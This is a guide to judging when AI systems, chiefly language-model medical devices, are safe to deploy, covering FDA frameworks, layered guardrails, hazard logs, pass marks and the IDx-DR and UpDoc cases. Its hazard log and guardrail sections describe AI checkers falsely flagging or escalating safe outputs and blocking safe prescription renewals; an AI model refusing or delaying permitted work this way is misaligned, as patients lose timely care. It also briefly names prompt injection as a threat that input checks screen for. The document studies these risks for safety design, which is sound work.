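# How to decide when an AI system is safe enough to deploy in high-stakes settings

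## What has to be decided, and about what kind of system

Before an AI system is used where its mistakes can injure people, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. That means setting a standard, testing the system against it, and then releasing, revising or abandoning the system. Makers of self-driving cars and general-purpose AI models face the same problem, but medicine has had a lot of practice with it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. These devices typically do one well-defined job, such as outlining a tumour on a scan or estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. Newer products use language models, programs that take in ordinary text and write text in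 reply, to summarise records, answer patients' questions and propose treatment. It is much harder to decide when these products are good enough.

### Safe for whom, doing what, instead of what

A model can be judged safe only for a particular use. A language model may be good enough to tell a pharmacist what a drug is for but not to choose a child's dose. American law already treats medical devices this way. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, the FDA judges a device's safety for the people it is meant for and under the conditions of use on its label. It also weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness.

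In August 2026 the FDA extended the idea to language models in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This discussion paper sets no requirements and is not draft guidance, but it offers a useful grid. One axis runs from software that only informs, through software that steers the user towards an action, to software that acts by itself. The other is the harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, repeats some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone how to adjust their insulin ranks high, even though the software only informs in both cases. Unsupervised software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below unsupervised software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.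 The user also matters, since a patient often cannot check an answer that a doctor would immediately reject.

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US nuclear regulator, argued that people never accept a risk in the abstract. They choose between options, so no single number can express "acceptable risk" for a whole society. The report also argued that no method for making such choices is value-free. For a medical AI system, the alternative, or comparator, might be a typical clinician, care as patients now receive it, or no care at all. A chatbot may be worse than a doctor's appointment but better than waiting three weeks for one. The choice of comparator therefore partly determines whether the system is judged safe enough, which is a reason to make that choice before testing begins.

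### One request, layer by layer

Patients and clinicians almost always deal with a layered system made up of an AI model and the rules, automatic checks and human reviewers that stand between its output and the patient. The model is usually a foundation model, a general-purpose model from another company. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026), written for health products that fall outside the medical-device rules, treats the whole system as the product under evaluation, including its databases, screens and terms of use. The FDA is leaning toward a similar approach. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's discussion paper as proposing to evaluate "the final user-facing device" rather than the foundation model alone.

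In an invented example, a group of general practices uses an AI assistant to handle repeat prescriptions. A patient who has taken naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for years asks for another three months' supply. Last month a hospital started her on warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the assistant should not propose the renewal.

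Her message first goes through an input check. Japan's guide describes keyword filters and small classifiers that turn away requests outside the product's purpose, refer people who mention self-harm to professional help, and look for prompt injection, which is text written to override the system's instructions. If she had written that she was vomiting blood, a good input check would have sent her to emergency care. But she wrote a polite, ordinary request for a drug she has had many times. An input check would not stop it, because the sign of danger is in her record rather than her message.

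Next the system fetches her record and the relevant prescribing guidance and hands both to the model, which drafts a decision. The fetching step, called retrieval, can give the model the right facts, but it cannot supply a hospital letter that nobody has filed or make the model use the facts well. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the second limit. An open OpenAI model reviewed the medication of 277 patients in north-west England using their coded health records, without any reference documents, and an expert clinician marked the reviews. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but it got all the problems and the remedy right in only 46.9% of patients. Errors of context outnumbered errors of fact by six to one. For instance, the model applied standard guidelines without adjusting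 for the person, or misunderstood how the health service delivers care. Newer models may do better, but the study suggests that adding reference documents addresses the smaller share of the errors.

The draft then passes through fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs that nobody should take together. Rules give the same result every time, and a clinician can read them. *Medi-Gemma* (2026), a design for a clinical decision-support system, places them after the language model, as the last automatic step before the clinician. A rule for naproxen and warfarin would stop this renewal if both drugs are in the record, but rules can't catch a danger that nobody has written a rule for.

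An output guardrail can cover some of that gap. A guardrail automatically blocks, changes or escalates a model's input or output when it looks unsafe or out of scope. Escalating means handing the case to a human clinician. The input check and the fixed rules can be guardrails too, but designers often use a second language model to check the output. In *CareGuardAI* (2026), a design for answering patients' questions, one such checker scores each draft for clinical danger and another scores it for invented or inconsistent facts. The system then releases the draft, sends it back for refinement or blocks it.

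Checkers of this sort are flexible, but they make mistakes of their own. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) reports that a language model judging replies from mental-health chatbots flagged 55 of 65 as needing a crisis resource, although all 65 already contained one. These were false alarms, in which a layer blocks or escalates a safe output. When asked only whether a recognised resource was present, the same model found it in 54 of those 55. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, in which the model extracts facts and clinician-written rules determine the verdict, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

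The next layer is review by a clinician, which Google's g-AMIE depends on heavily. The AI interviews the patient, a separate guardrail removes any individual medical advice, and a physician must read, edit and authorise the diagnosis and plan before the patient sees them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this system in 60 simulated consultations with actors. The physician's screen shows the whole conversation next to the AI's draft note, which matters because drafts leave things out. In one case reproduced in the paper, the note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care.

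A reviewer who knows the patient may catch problems that no rule covers, but may also approve the system's output without checking it properly. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), attributes such over-reliance partly to the authoritative tone in which language models present uncertain answers. And if the hospital's letter about the warfarin hasn't yet been added to the patient's record, the model, the rules, the guardrail and the clinician will all miss it, because they all rely on that record. This is one reason to test the layers as a whole.

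Finally, the system logs the request, the documents it fetched, the draft, and anything a guardrail blocked. Logging doesn't prevent an error as it happens, but without it nobody could later work out why the patient got naproxen or notice that the same thing had happened to forty others. Residual risk is the risk patients still face after all the layers have been applied.

### Why language models are harder to clear

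Testers of older medical software could run it on a representative sample of its possible inputs and check the outputs. Eglovitch reports that the FDA now doubts this will work for language models, because their range of inputs and outputs may be too large for such testing to be practical. A renewal assistant, for example, receives whatever patients type, including misspelt drug names, two requests in one message and unrelated questions, whereas a program that reads chest X-rays receives only chest X-rays.

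FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, notes that these products can also give different outputs for the same input, sometimes by design. So one correct answer on a test case does not show that the next run will be correct. Developers can reduce the randomness, as Japan's guide recommends for factual work, but they also have to deal with small changes in the input's wording that change the answer.

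The third difficulty is that a product can change without its maker doing anything. The FDA observed in the same briefing that foundation models are seldom made for one product or meant as medical devices, and the companies that build on them are usually not the ones that trained them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that a product maker may not be able to see how its supplier trained, tested or updated the model, yet remains responsible for showing that its own device is safe. The FDA has asked the industry how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. The maker's own changes to the instructions, retrieval or guardrails raise the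 same worry that earlier test results may no longer describe the current system.

One solution is to limit the language model's role. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in which a language model converses with the patient while a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision, governs the medical decision. The Congressional Research Service, however, wrote in 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which includes language models. The two accounts may differ only over whether a product that combines a language model with a fixed protocol counts as a generative AI device.

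### Three decisions, three sets of people

"Approved" can mean that a developer has released a product, that a regulator has permitted its sale, or that a hospital has chosen to use it. Different people make these decisions, and they need different evidence.

The developer decides whether to release the system. Japan's guide recommends a meeting of the development team, quality staff, a medical adviser and senior executives, which can end in a go, a no-go, or a conditional go, in which the product reaches a limited group while the team fixes minor faults. The people at the meeting judge whether the system meets the standard they set for it.

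A regulator decides whether the developer may market the product for a stated medical purpose. Many products never face this decision. Joyce and colleagues note that much administrative and documentation software falls outside the FDA's authority, and some of it outside any federal regulation. A regulator's authorization covers the use on the label, and what the regulator can require beforehand varies by country and product.

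A hospital or practice then decides whether to use the system with its own staff and patients. The renewal assistant might do well in practices that receive hospital letters electronically within the hour and do harm in a clinic that gets them by post ten days later. Neither the developer nor the regulator can judge from a distance how it will do in a particular clinic. Joyce and colleagues want a governance body to review each tool according to its risk, with named people accountable for it, but they found no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when clinicians use AI. Hospitals are working out their own. In *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the chief medical information officer of WakeMed, in North Carolina, describes starting with small pilots among keen clinicians and never yet letting AI reach a patient without a human in between.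 Parkview Health, in Indiana, sorts tools into high, medium and low risk and checks the high-risk ones most closely. The individual clinician still has to accept, change or reject each of the system's proposals.

### The order of the work

The steps below run roughly in sequence, though a bad result at any of them can send the developer back to an earlier one.

1. Define the use, the users and the alternative, and list the hazards. A hazard is a way in which the system could lead to harm, such as approving a drug the patient should no longer take.
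2. Set the acceptance criteria, the measurable conditions that the system must meet to be released. A common one is non-inferiority: evidence that the system is not worse than its comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance.
3. Build the tests and choose who grades them. The main tool is a held-out test set, made of cases that the developers have neither seen nor used to improve the system. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, goes alongside it.
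4. Work out how many test cases the claim needs.
5. Test the layers together, measuring false alarms and each layer's catch rate, which is the share of unsafe outputs reaching a layer that the layer stops.
6. Test with clinicians and patients. A silent trial, also called shadow deployment, often comes first: the system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from those giving care.
7. Decide when to stop revising, using a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance that ends development, testing or use.
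8. Write the safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use, and decide who signs it.
9. Meet the regulator's requirements, where there are any.
10. Release in stages and watch for drift, a change in performance over time because patients, practice or the model have changed. Withdraw the system if it no longer meets the standard.

### The invented example in numbers

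The renewal assistant and its figures are invented. It proposes 50,000 prescription renewals a year, of which 2% would be unsafe. Its automatic checks, counted together as one guardrail, catch 90% of the unsafe renewals. A clinician reviews what remains and catches 80% of the unsafe renewals that the guardrail missed. The same clinician might catch a larger share without a guardrail, if the guardrail tends to remove the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones.

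## Define the use and list the ways it can cause harm

The renewal assistant's hypothetical rate of 2% unsafe proposals holds only for a particular set of requests. Few of its proposals would be dangerous if the practices let it renew only skin creams, but more would be if they also let it adjust doses. The developer therefore writes down what the assistant is for before listing what could go wrong.

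### Writing the intended-use statement

An intended-use statement covers the task, the users, the patients, the exclusions and how much the system does without a human. IMDRF (2025), a forum of national device regulators, points out that medical software works among other software, hardware, networks and people, and that all of these interact. A statement that describes only the software's function leaves most of this out. For the invented assistant, it might read:

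> The assistant helps prescribers in general practice handle repeat-prescription requests from registered adults. It compares each request with the patient's record and the practice's prescribing guidance, and recommends whether to renew the same drug at the same dose for up to three months. A prescriber reviews every recommended renewal before the pharmacy receives it. The assistant does not start drugs, change doses, or handle controlled drugs or requests from pregnant patients. It passes those requests to a clinician.

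Limiting the use to renewing the same drug at the same dose narrows the testing. The developer needs test cases in which something has changed since the last prescription, such as a new drug, a new diagnosis or worse kidney test results. If the use also included dose changes, the developer would need a second set of cases covering arithmetic, units and body weight, and clinicians would have to agree on the right dose in each.

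Because the users are prescribers, the developer can count on them to catch some errors, but only as many as prescribers catch in a trial. If receptionists approved the proposals instead, the developer would need to show that receptionists notice dangerous drug combinations. The choice of user can also determine whether a regulator is involved. According to the Congressional Research Service, US law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device if it gives recommendations to health professionals who can review the basis for each one themselves. Software that sends the same recommendations straight to patients would not qualify for this exclusion.

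A statement of use that covers "adults" includes a 90-year-old with failing kidneys and eleven prescriptions. Either the test cases should include enough patients like this, or the statement should exclude them. Exclusions also need testing, because they protect nobody if the software answers anyway. If controlled drugs are excluded, for example, the assistant has to recognise a request for one whether it uses the brand name, the chemical name or a misspelling of either. Pregnancy is harder to detect, since the patient may not have told the practice.

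The evidence a developer needs depends most on how much the system does without human review. In the invented figures, 1,000 of the 50,000 proposals a year are unsafe. The guardrail stops 900 of them and the clinician stops another 80, so 20 reach patients. If the assistant issued renewals without a clinician's review, 100 would reach patients, and the developer would have to show that the automatic checks were good enough on their own.

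A careful statement of intended use doesn't help much if people use the product for something else. Hall Render advises companies to look beyond their own claims and consider realistic outputs, how users interact with the tool, and the clinical setting. Some patients will use the request box to ask about side effects. A tired prescriber may approve a whole screen of proposals at once. The developer can predict both, so the analysis of what could go wrong should include them.

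### From hazard to residual risk

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under its 2019 edition, the manufacturer starts from the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, then works out how each could lead to harm. The standard defines a "hazard" as a potential source of harm. A "hazardous situation" arises when a sequence of events exposes a person to that hazard.

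If the prescriber approves the naproxen request while the warfarin letter sits in a tray, the patient has both drugs at home, which is the hazardous situation. The harm would be a bleed, which may or may not happen.

Risk, in the standard, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Since many people in a hazardous situation escape unhurt, the manufacturer can split the probability in two:

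P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Testing the assistant can help estimate P1. With the invented figures, the estimate for all unsafe renewals together is 20 in 50,000, or 1 in 2,500. P2 has to come from clinical studies of what happens to people who take the two drugs together. If nobody can estimate a probability, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and works from those.

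The manufacturer then compares each risk with criteria it has already fixed and reduces the risks that are too high. The standard lists the possible controls in order of preference: safer design, then protective measures such as a guardrail, then warnings and training. A fixed rule that blocks naproxen with warfarin is better than an on-screen reminder to look for hospital letters, which works only if a busy prescriber reads it. After adding a control, the manufacturer estimates the risk again and checks whether the control has created a new hazard. If the residual risk is still too high and no further control is practical, the manufacturer must assess whether the medical benefit outweighs it. It also judges the residual risks together, since forty small ones may add up to a large one.

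England has a separate standard, DCB0129, for manufacturers of health IT, including software that is not a medical device. It covers only harm to patients. The 2018 version requires the manufacturer to keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and its causes, effects, controls and remaining risk. A clinical safety officer oversees the log. The accompanying guidance offers five grades of severity (minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic) and five of likelihood, from very low to very high. A single death counts as major. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or practice using the software to keep its own log, which can include local hazards such as hospital letters that arrive by post.

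Four rows of the assistant's log might look like this. The ratings are invented, like the assistant.

| Hazard | Cause | Possible harm and severity | Likelihood before controls | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a drug that has become dangerous for the patient | A hospital has started warfarin, and the letter is not in the record or the model overlooks it | Serious bleeding (major) | Medium | Fixed rule on drug pairs; a question to the patient about new drugs and hospital visits; prescriber's review | Low likelihood, still major. Remains if the letter is missing and the patient forgets to mention the drug |
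| Misses an emergency in the request | The patient mentions black stools in passing, and the input check looks for plainer wording | Late treatment of a bleed (major) | Low | Input check tuned on indirect descriptions; notice telling patients where to report urgent symptoms | Very low likelihood, still major |
| Refuses or delays a safe renewal | The guardrail misreads an old warning, and the request waits over a weekend | The patient runs out of epilepsy tablets and has a seizure (major) | Medium | Time limit for a human reply; short emergency supply | Low likelihood, still major. Depends on weekend staffing |
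| Escalates so many safe requests that prescribers stop reading them | The guardrail is too cautious | A prescriber approves an unsafe renewal (major) | Medium | Limit on false alarms; occasional test cases among the real ones | Unknown until prescribers use it |

One control in the first row, asking the patient whether anyone has given her a new drug since her last prescription, came from the analysis. It is the only control in that row that can work without the letter.

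Developers easily overlook the last two rows, because refusing or escalating feels like the safe choice. According to Hall Render, the FDA notes in its August 2026 paper that escalating too little can delay care, while escalating too much can lead to unnecessary care, use up staff time and money, make patients anxious and reduce their trust. Stopping many safe proposals is hard to avoid when most proposals are safe. Of the invented assistant's 50,000 proposals, 49,000 are safe, so a guardrail that stopped only 2% of those would stop 980 safe renewals a year, more than the 900 unsafe ones it catches.

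A hazard log contains only the hazards somebody thought of, and it is more likely to miss some when users can make open-ended requests. The team should keep adding rows from red teaming and real incidents. The ratings are also judgements at first, and two sensible clinicians may disagree about whether a delayed renewal is "low" or "medium" until tests provide a figure.

### The FDA's two-axis grid

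A hazard log can run to many pages, so regulators also need a quicker way to tell which functions to examine most closely. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper includes a grid with one axis for how independently the software acts and another for the harm a wrong output could do. An FDA press release calls the grid only a possible framework.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four positions on the first axis. Software at the lowest position gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke. Software at the second gives information that directs an action, such as, in the FDA's example, a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. Software at the third and fourth positions acts by making a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting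 a set of clinical orders. At the third it does so under a health professional's supervision, and at the fourth it does so alone.

A function that acts alone isn't automatically in the highest-risk group, as the law firm WSGR points out, because the second axis also counts, as in the FDA's contrast between strep throat and stroke. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The second axis closely matches severity, but independence isn't a probability. An independent system may make few errors, but nobody is there to catch them before they affect the patient, so independence is at best a rough guide to how likely an error is to cause harm.

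The FDA proposes to judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render explains that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, more personal or closer to an action, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it any less directive. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with diabetes that people with her readings usually take two more units of insulin. She will probably take this as an instruction, whatever the developer calls it. A test based on wording would let developers make a product seem less risky by rephrasing its outputs, even if patients still acted on them in the same way.

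Conversations complicate this because a chat can open with general facts about blood pressure and end by telling the patient to skip tonight's tablet. Crowell & Moring report that the agency is therefore looking at risk across realistic conversations. Developers who test only single questions will miss part of the risk.

The FDA is also considering whether functions carry more risk when patients use them than when professionals do, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency asks a similar question about generalists who use tools in a specialist's field. It also reasons that software that measures something or processes a signal may rank as higher risk, even if its output doesn't tell the user what to do, because even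 a professional often can't check the result.

The renewal assistant is hard to place. Formally, it only proposes renewals and a prescriber decides, but it comes close to acting under supervision if the prescriber clicks through a list of prescriptions the software has already filled in. Its place on the severity axis depends on the patient as much as the drug, since naproxen is a routine painkiller for most people but a serious danger to someone on warfarin. It is safest to place the assistant by the worst error it could plausibly make within its intended use, because otherwise a long list of harmless renewals would hide the few dangerous ones.

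Even a developer who found the right place on the grid wouldn't know what to do next. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the agency's existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk).

### UpDoc: a fixed calculation behind a conversation

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that gives people with diabetes instructions for taking insulin. Bad advice about insulin can put someone in hospital within hours. The public documents show how the company narrowed the app's use.

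FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits UpDoc's intended use to adults with type 2 diabetes, by prescription only, and excludes anyone with type 1. A trained health professional first enters each patient's plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing or speaking to the app. The software works out the next instruction from the professional's settings.

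In that summary, the FDA describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service" but never mentions a language model. According to the law firm Steptoe, UpDoc itself says the app uses "patient-facing large language models", and the model handles only the conversation.

The FDA's clearance letter (2025) comes with the company's summary, which describes several controls of the kind a hazard log would contain. An adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20% unless the professional sets a different limit. Repeated reductions trigger a professional's review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The lock guards against raising the dose of someone who is falling ill, but it could escalate too often, because even a trivial symptom triggers it if the plan doesn't cover that symptom.

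UpDoc reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, in this case d-Nav, another insulin dose calculator. The FDA wrote "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies", and the company states that it did no clinical testing. The only evidence the FDA accepted was usability studies and software documentation. The documentation covered requirements, testing, risk analysis and cybersecurity. In the usability studies, patients and professionals showed that they could carry out the critical tasks safely, but the FDA gives no number of participants and no error rates.

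That package is defensible for a dose calculator. Fixed logic always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and d-Nav already did a similar calculation. The weak point is the step before the calculation, when the app records the reading the patient says aloud. Suppose a patient says "one-fifteen" and the app records 150. A reading of 115 is within a typical target range and 150 is above it, so the fixed logic could follow its rules and still raise a dose that should have stayed the same. The 20% limit would restrain one such mistake, but not a series of them. The FDA describes testing across the expected scenarios of use, so the company may have measured how often this happens, but neither public document gives a figure.

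The FDA also cleared a plan that lets the company make certain updates without a new application. The permitted updates include new ways of entering data, such as voice commands. According to the FDA, data imported from alternative sources must match manually entered values exactly. Every update must also preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the company could not use this plan to have a language model decide doses.

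The clearance therefore provides no evidence that a language model can safely choose a dose, because no language model chose one. It also doesn't show whether patients who use UpDoc do better than patients who don't. The US health department doesn't appear to regard the clearance as a precedent for generative AI. In September 2026, nine months after the clearance, a department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI. This may be because the FDA's 2024 briefing reserves that term for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. The app could still calculate a dose without chat and voice, which the company's summary lists beside the keypad as ways of entering data.

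Steptoe expects later companies to give the model a little more of the decision with each product. In the invented renewal assistant, the model already drafts the decision to renew, and the fixed rules can only veto it. If the developer followed UpDoc's design instead, the model would identify which drug the patient wants, and rules written by clinicians would determine whether to renew it. This design would be easier to test, but it would have to send a clinician every request that depended on information in a free-text hospital letter, including the one about warfarin.

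## Set the pass mark before testing

The hazard log lists what the renewal assistant could get wrong. The developer next has to decide what rate of those errors is acceptable, and write it down before anyone sees a test result. After a year's work on a product, a team can easily find reasons to excuse the errors that testing reveals.

A team should also decide what counts as an error before testing. *Paper to Pixels* describes CANDO, software that scores pen-and-paper tests for patients who ignore one side of space. Accuracy on the worst subtest was about 75% when the researchers counted only exact scores as correct, and about 95% when they allowed scores to be off by up to 2.5% of the maximum. Either definition is defensible, but a team that chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that lets its system pass.

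Regulators have offered little help so far. Lenz points out that the FDA's 2026 discussion paper doesn't explain how makers of generative AI devices should work out the requirements that their acceptance criteria would be based on, and argues that this question should come first.

### Four ways to choose a standard

The simplest standard is a fixed error rate, such as no more than one unsafe answer in 1,000. It is easy to understand, and testers can check it without recruiting clinicians for a comparison. But the number needs a justification, because one in 1,000 may be much stricter or much laxer than the care patients get now.

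Non-inferiority ties the standard to what clinicians achieve. If e(AI) is the system's error rate, e(C) is the comparator's and δ is the margin, the developer has to show that

e(AI) − e(C) < δ

Suppose clinicians miss 10 of every 100 emergencies and the margin is 2 in 100. The test then has to rule out that the system misses 12 or more. Some margin is unavoidable, because no finite test can prove that two rates are equal. But whoever sets it has decided to accept up to two more missed emergencies in 100 in return for, say, a faster answer. These extra misses can add up if each new product only has to come close to the one before it. A system can also meet this standard and still perform badly if clinicians are bad at the task.

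Under a net-benefit standard, a system passes if patients do better overall with it than with the care they get now. This matters most where many people get no care. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. Suppose half of those with eye disease see an ophthalmologist, who catches 73% of cases, the highest of three estimates the paper cites. Current care then finds about 37 of every 100 cases. If family doctors photographed two-thirds of the patients and the system caught only 60% of the cases among them, it would find 40. The standard is hard to apply because developers seldom know what would have happened without the system. It also lets small gains for many patients outweigh a serious injury to one.

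British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For the renewal assistant, asking each patient about new drugs takes a few seconds and may catch the missing warfarin letter, so the developer should add the question even if the assistant already meets its target. A fixed rate gives the developer no reason to improve the system after it meets the target. But "reasonably practicable" isn't a number, so a test can't show that the system has achieved it, and a developer and a bereaved family may disagree about which precautions it required. The rule works better as an addition to a numerical limit than as a replacement for one.

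### Which clinician?

A developer who compares the system with clinicians must specify which ones. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA suggests in a discussion paper that many devices could be compared with either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice".

These can be very different standards. A device that matches the median clinician is worse than about half of them, so a patient with a good doctor could lose by switching to it. A panel's consensus reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and few clinicians working alone would agree with it every time. The gap is large in eye disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes caught on average 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that expert graders identified from photographs.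 A device that caught 60% would beat the ophthalmologists in two of those studies and still miss 40% of the cases the graders found.

DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two further questions from the FDA's paper. The first is whether to compare the device with generalists or specialists. If family doctors will use a tool in place of a referral, the natural comparison is with specialists, because the patient would otherwise get a specialist's judgement. The second is whether to measure the device alone or together with the clinician using it. For the renewal assistant, their combined performance matters most, because a prescriber reviews every renewal it recommends.

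When the pass mark applies to the user and the software together, how accurate the software must be depends on who uses it. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation, estimated how accurate an AI adviser would have to be to keep the final error rate below 10%. Novices doing complex tasks needed an adviser with 89% accuracy, while clinicians with ten years' experience doing simple tasks needed one with 81%. The exact figures don't mean much, because the model of how people rely on advice came from data on people who weren't nurses. But it's plausible that novices doing complex tasks need a more accurate adviser, so a developer who tests with senior pharmacists shouldn't assume that the result holds for trainees.

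### IDx-DR: limits agreed before the trial

The trial of IDx-DR by Abràmoff and colleagues is an early example of a company setting its standard in advance. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. It decides without a clinician whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. Its maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and the researchers designed the trial with advice from the FDA.

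The trial had targets for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The system had to meet both targets. A contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the end. Nobody analysed the data during the trial.

In 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures for the AI system after four hours' training. A specialist reading centre graded separate, more detailed photographs to decide who had the disease. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system detected 173 of them.

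| Measure | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | below 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The company's headline claim was that the system had beaten its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above the target. The interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial ruled out a rate below 75% but didn't establish that the true rate was above 85%. Anyone setting a standard should state both the performance they hope for and the worst they are prepared to risk.

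The rules must also cover cases where the system gives no answer. IDx-DR could not read the photographs of 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower sensitivity to 83%. That may be too harsh, because a practice can refer anyone whose photographs are unreadable. A later study of the system in ordinary use, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, also found that sensitivity and specificity fell when the researchers included patients with missing or unreadable photographs.

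In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis on its own in any field of medicine. According to the published explanation, the targets were based on expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. The explanation doesn't cover why missing 15% of cases would be acceptable to patients, although the comparison with ophthalmologists suggests that many ophthalmologists were already missing more.

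### Does AI have to be safer than people?

Many doctors and members of the public want medical AI to make fewer errors than humans do. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 other adults in Sweden. It described three medical tasks, gave the human error rate for each, and asked how many errors an AI should be allowed to make. In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need emergency care. The nurse correctly refers 84 of 100 true emergencies. The doctors wanted the AI to refer 95, and the public wanted it to refer all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 people who don't need emergency care, and both groups wanted the AI to cut that to 50. The pattern was similar for the other two tasks. Only 45% of the doctors and 31% of the public replied, so people with strong views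 may be over-represented.

Both demands are hard to meet at once. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Rasmus Arvidsson says that an AI that never misses a serious disease is easy to build, because it can label everyone as sick. No test can prove that a system will never miss an emergency, so the public's figure can't be used as a pass mark.

Specialists also want a high pass mark. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (2021) covered ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology. Of about 630 respondents, 64% said that AI used for screening should do better than the average specialist, and 80% said the same of AI that advises on a diagnosis. The higher figure for advisory AI may seem surprising, since the specialist can still correct its mistakes.

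A smaller poll shows how far such answers can be from current practice. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a poll of the radiology department at a Copenhagen hospital, where the researchers had just introduced software that looks for arthritis in knee X-rays. The software had misclassified its first patient. The 44 staff in the analysis, who included secretaries as well as radiologists, would accept a wrong diagnosis in 11.3% of cases from people and 6.8% from AI. Earlier research had put human readers' error rate at 10–14% and the software's at 13%, so neither would have met the department's limit for AI.

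Some of this strictness has nothing to do with AI. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, most family doctors said they would accept missing 0.1–1.0% of heart attacks and related emergencies, but the estimated miss rate at the time was 0.5–5.0%. People who state an acceptable error rate may be describing the care they would like rather than the minimum they would accept.

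People can answer differently from how they do in surveys when they have to make trade-offs. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked combinations of error rate, decision-maker and checking by a second reader. They cared much more about the error rate and having a second reader than about whether a human or an AI made the decision. They hardly minded whether the second reader was a human or an AI. So the surveys are weak evidence that patients would reject an AI that is as good as their doctor.

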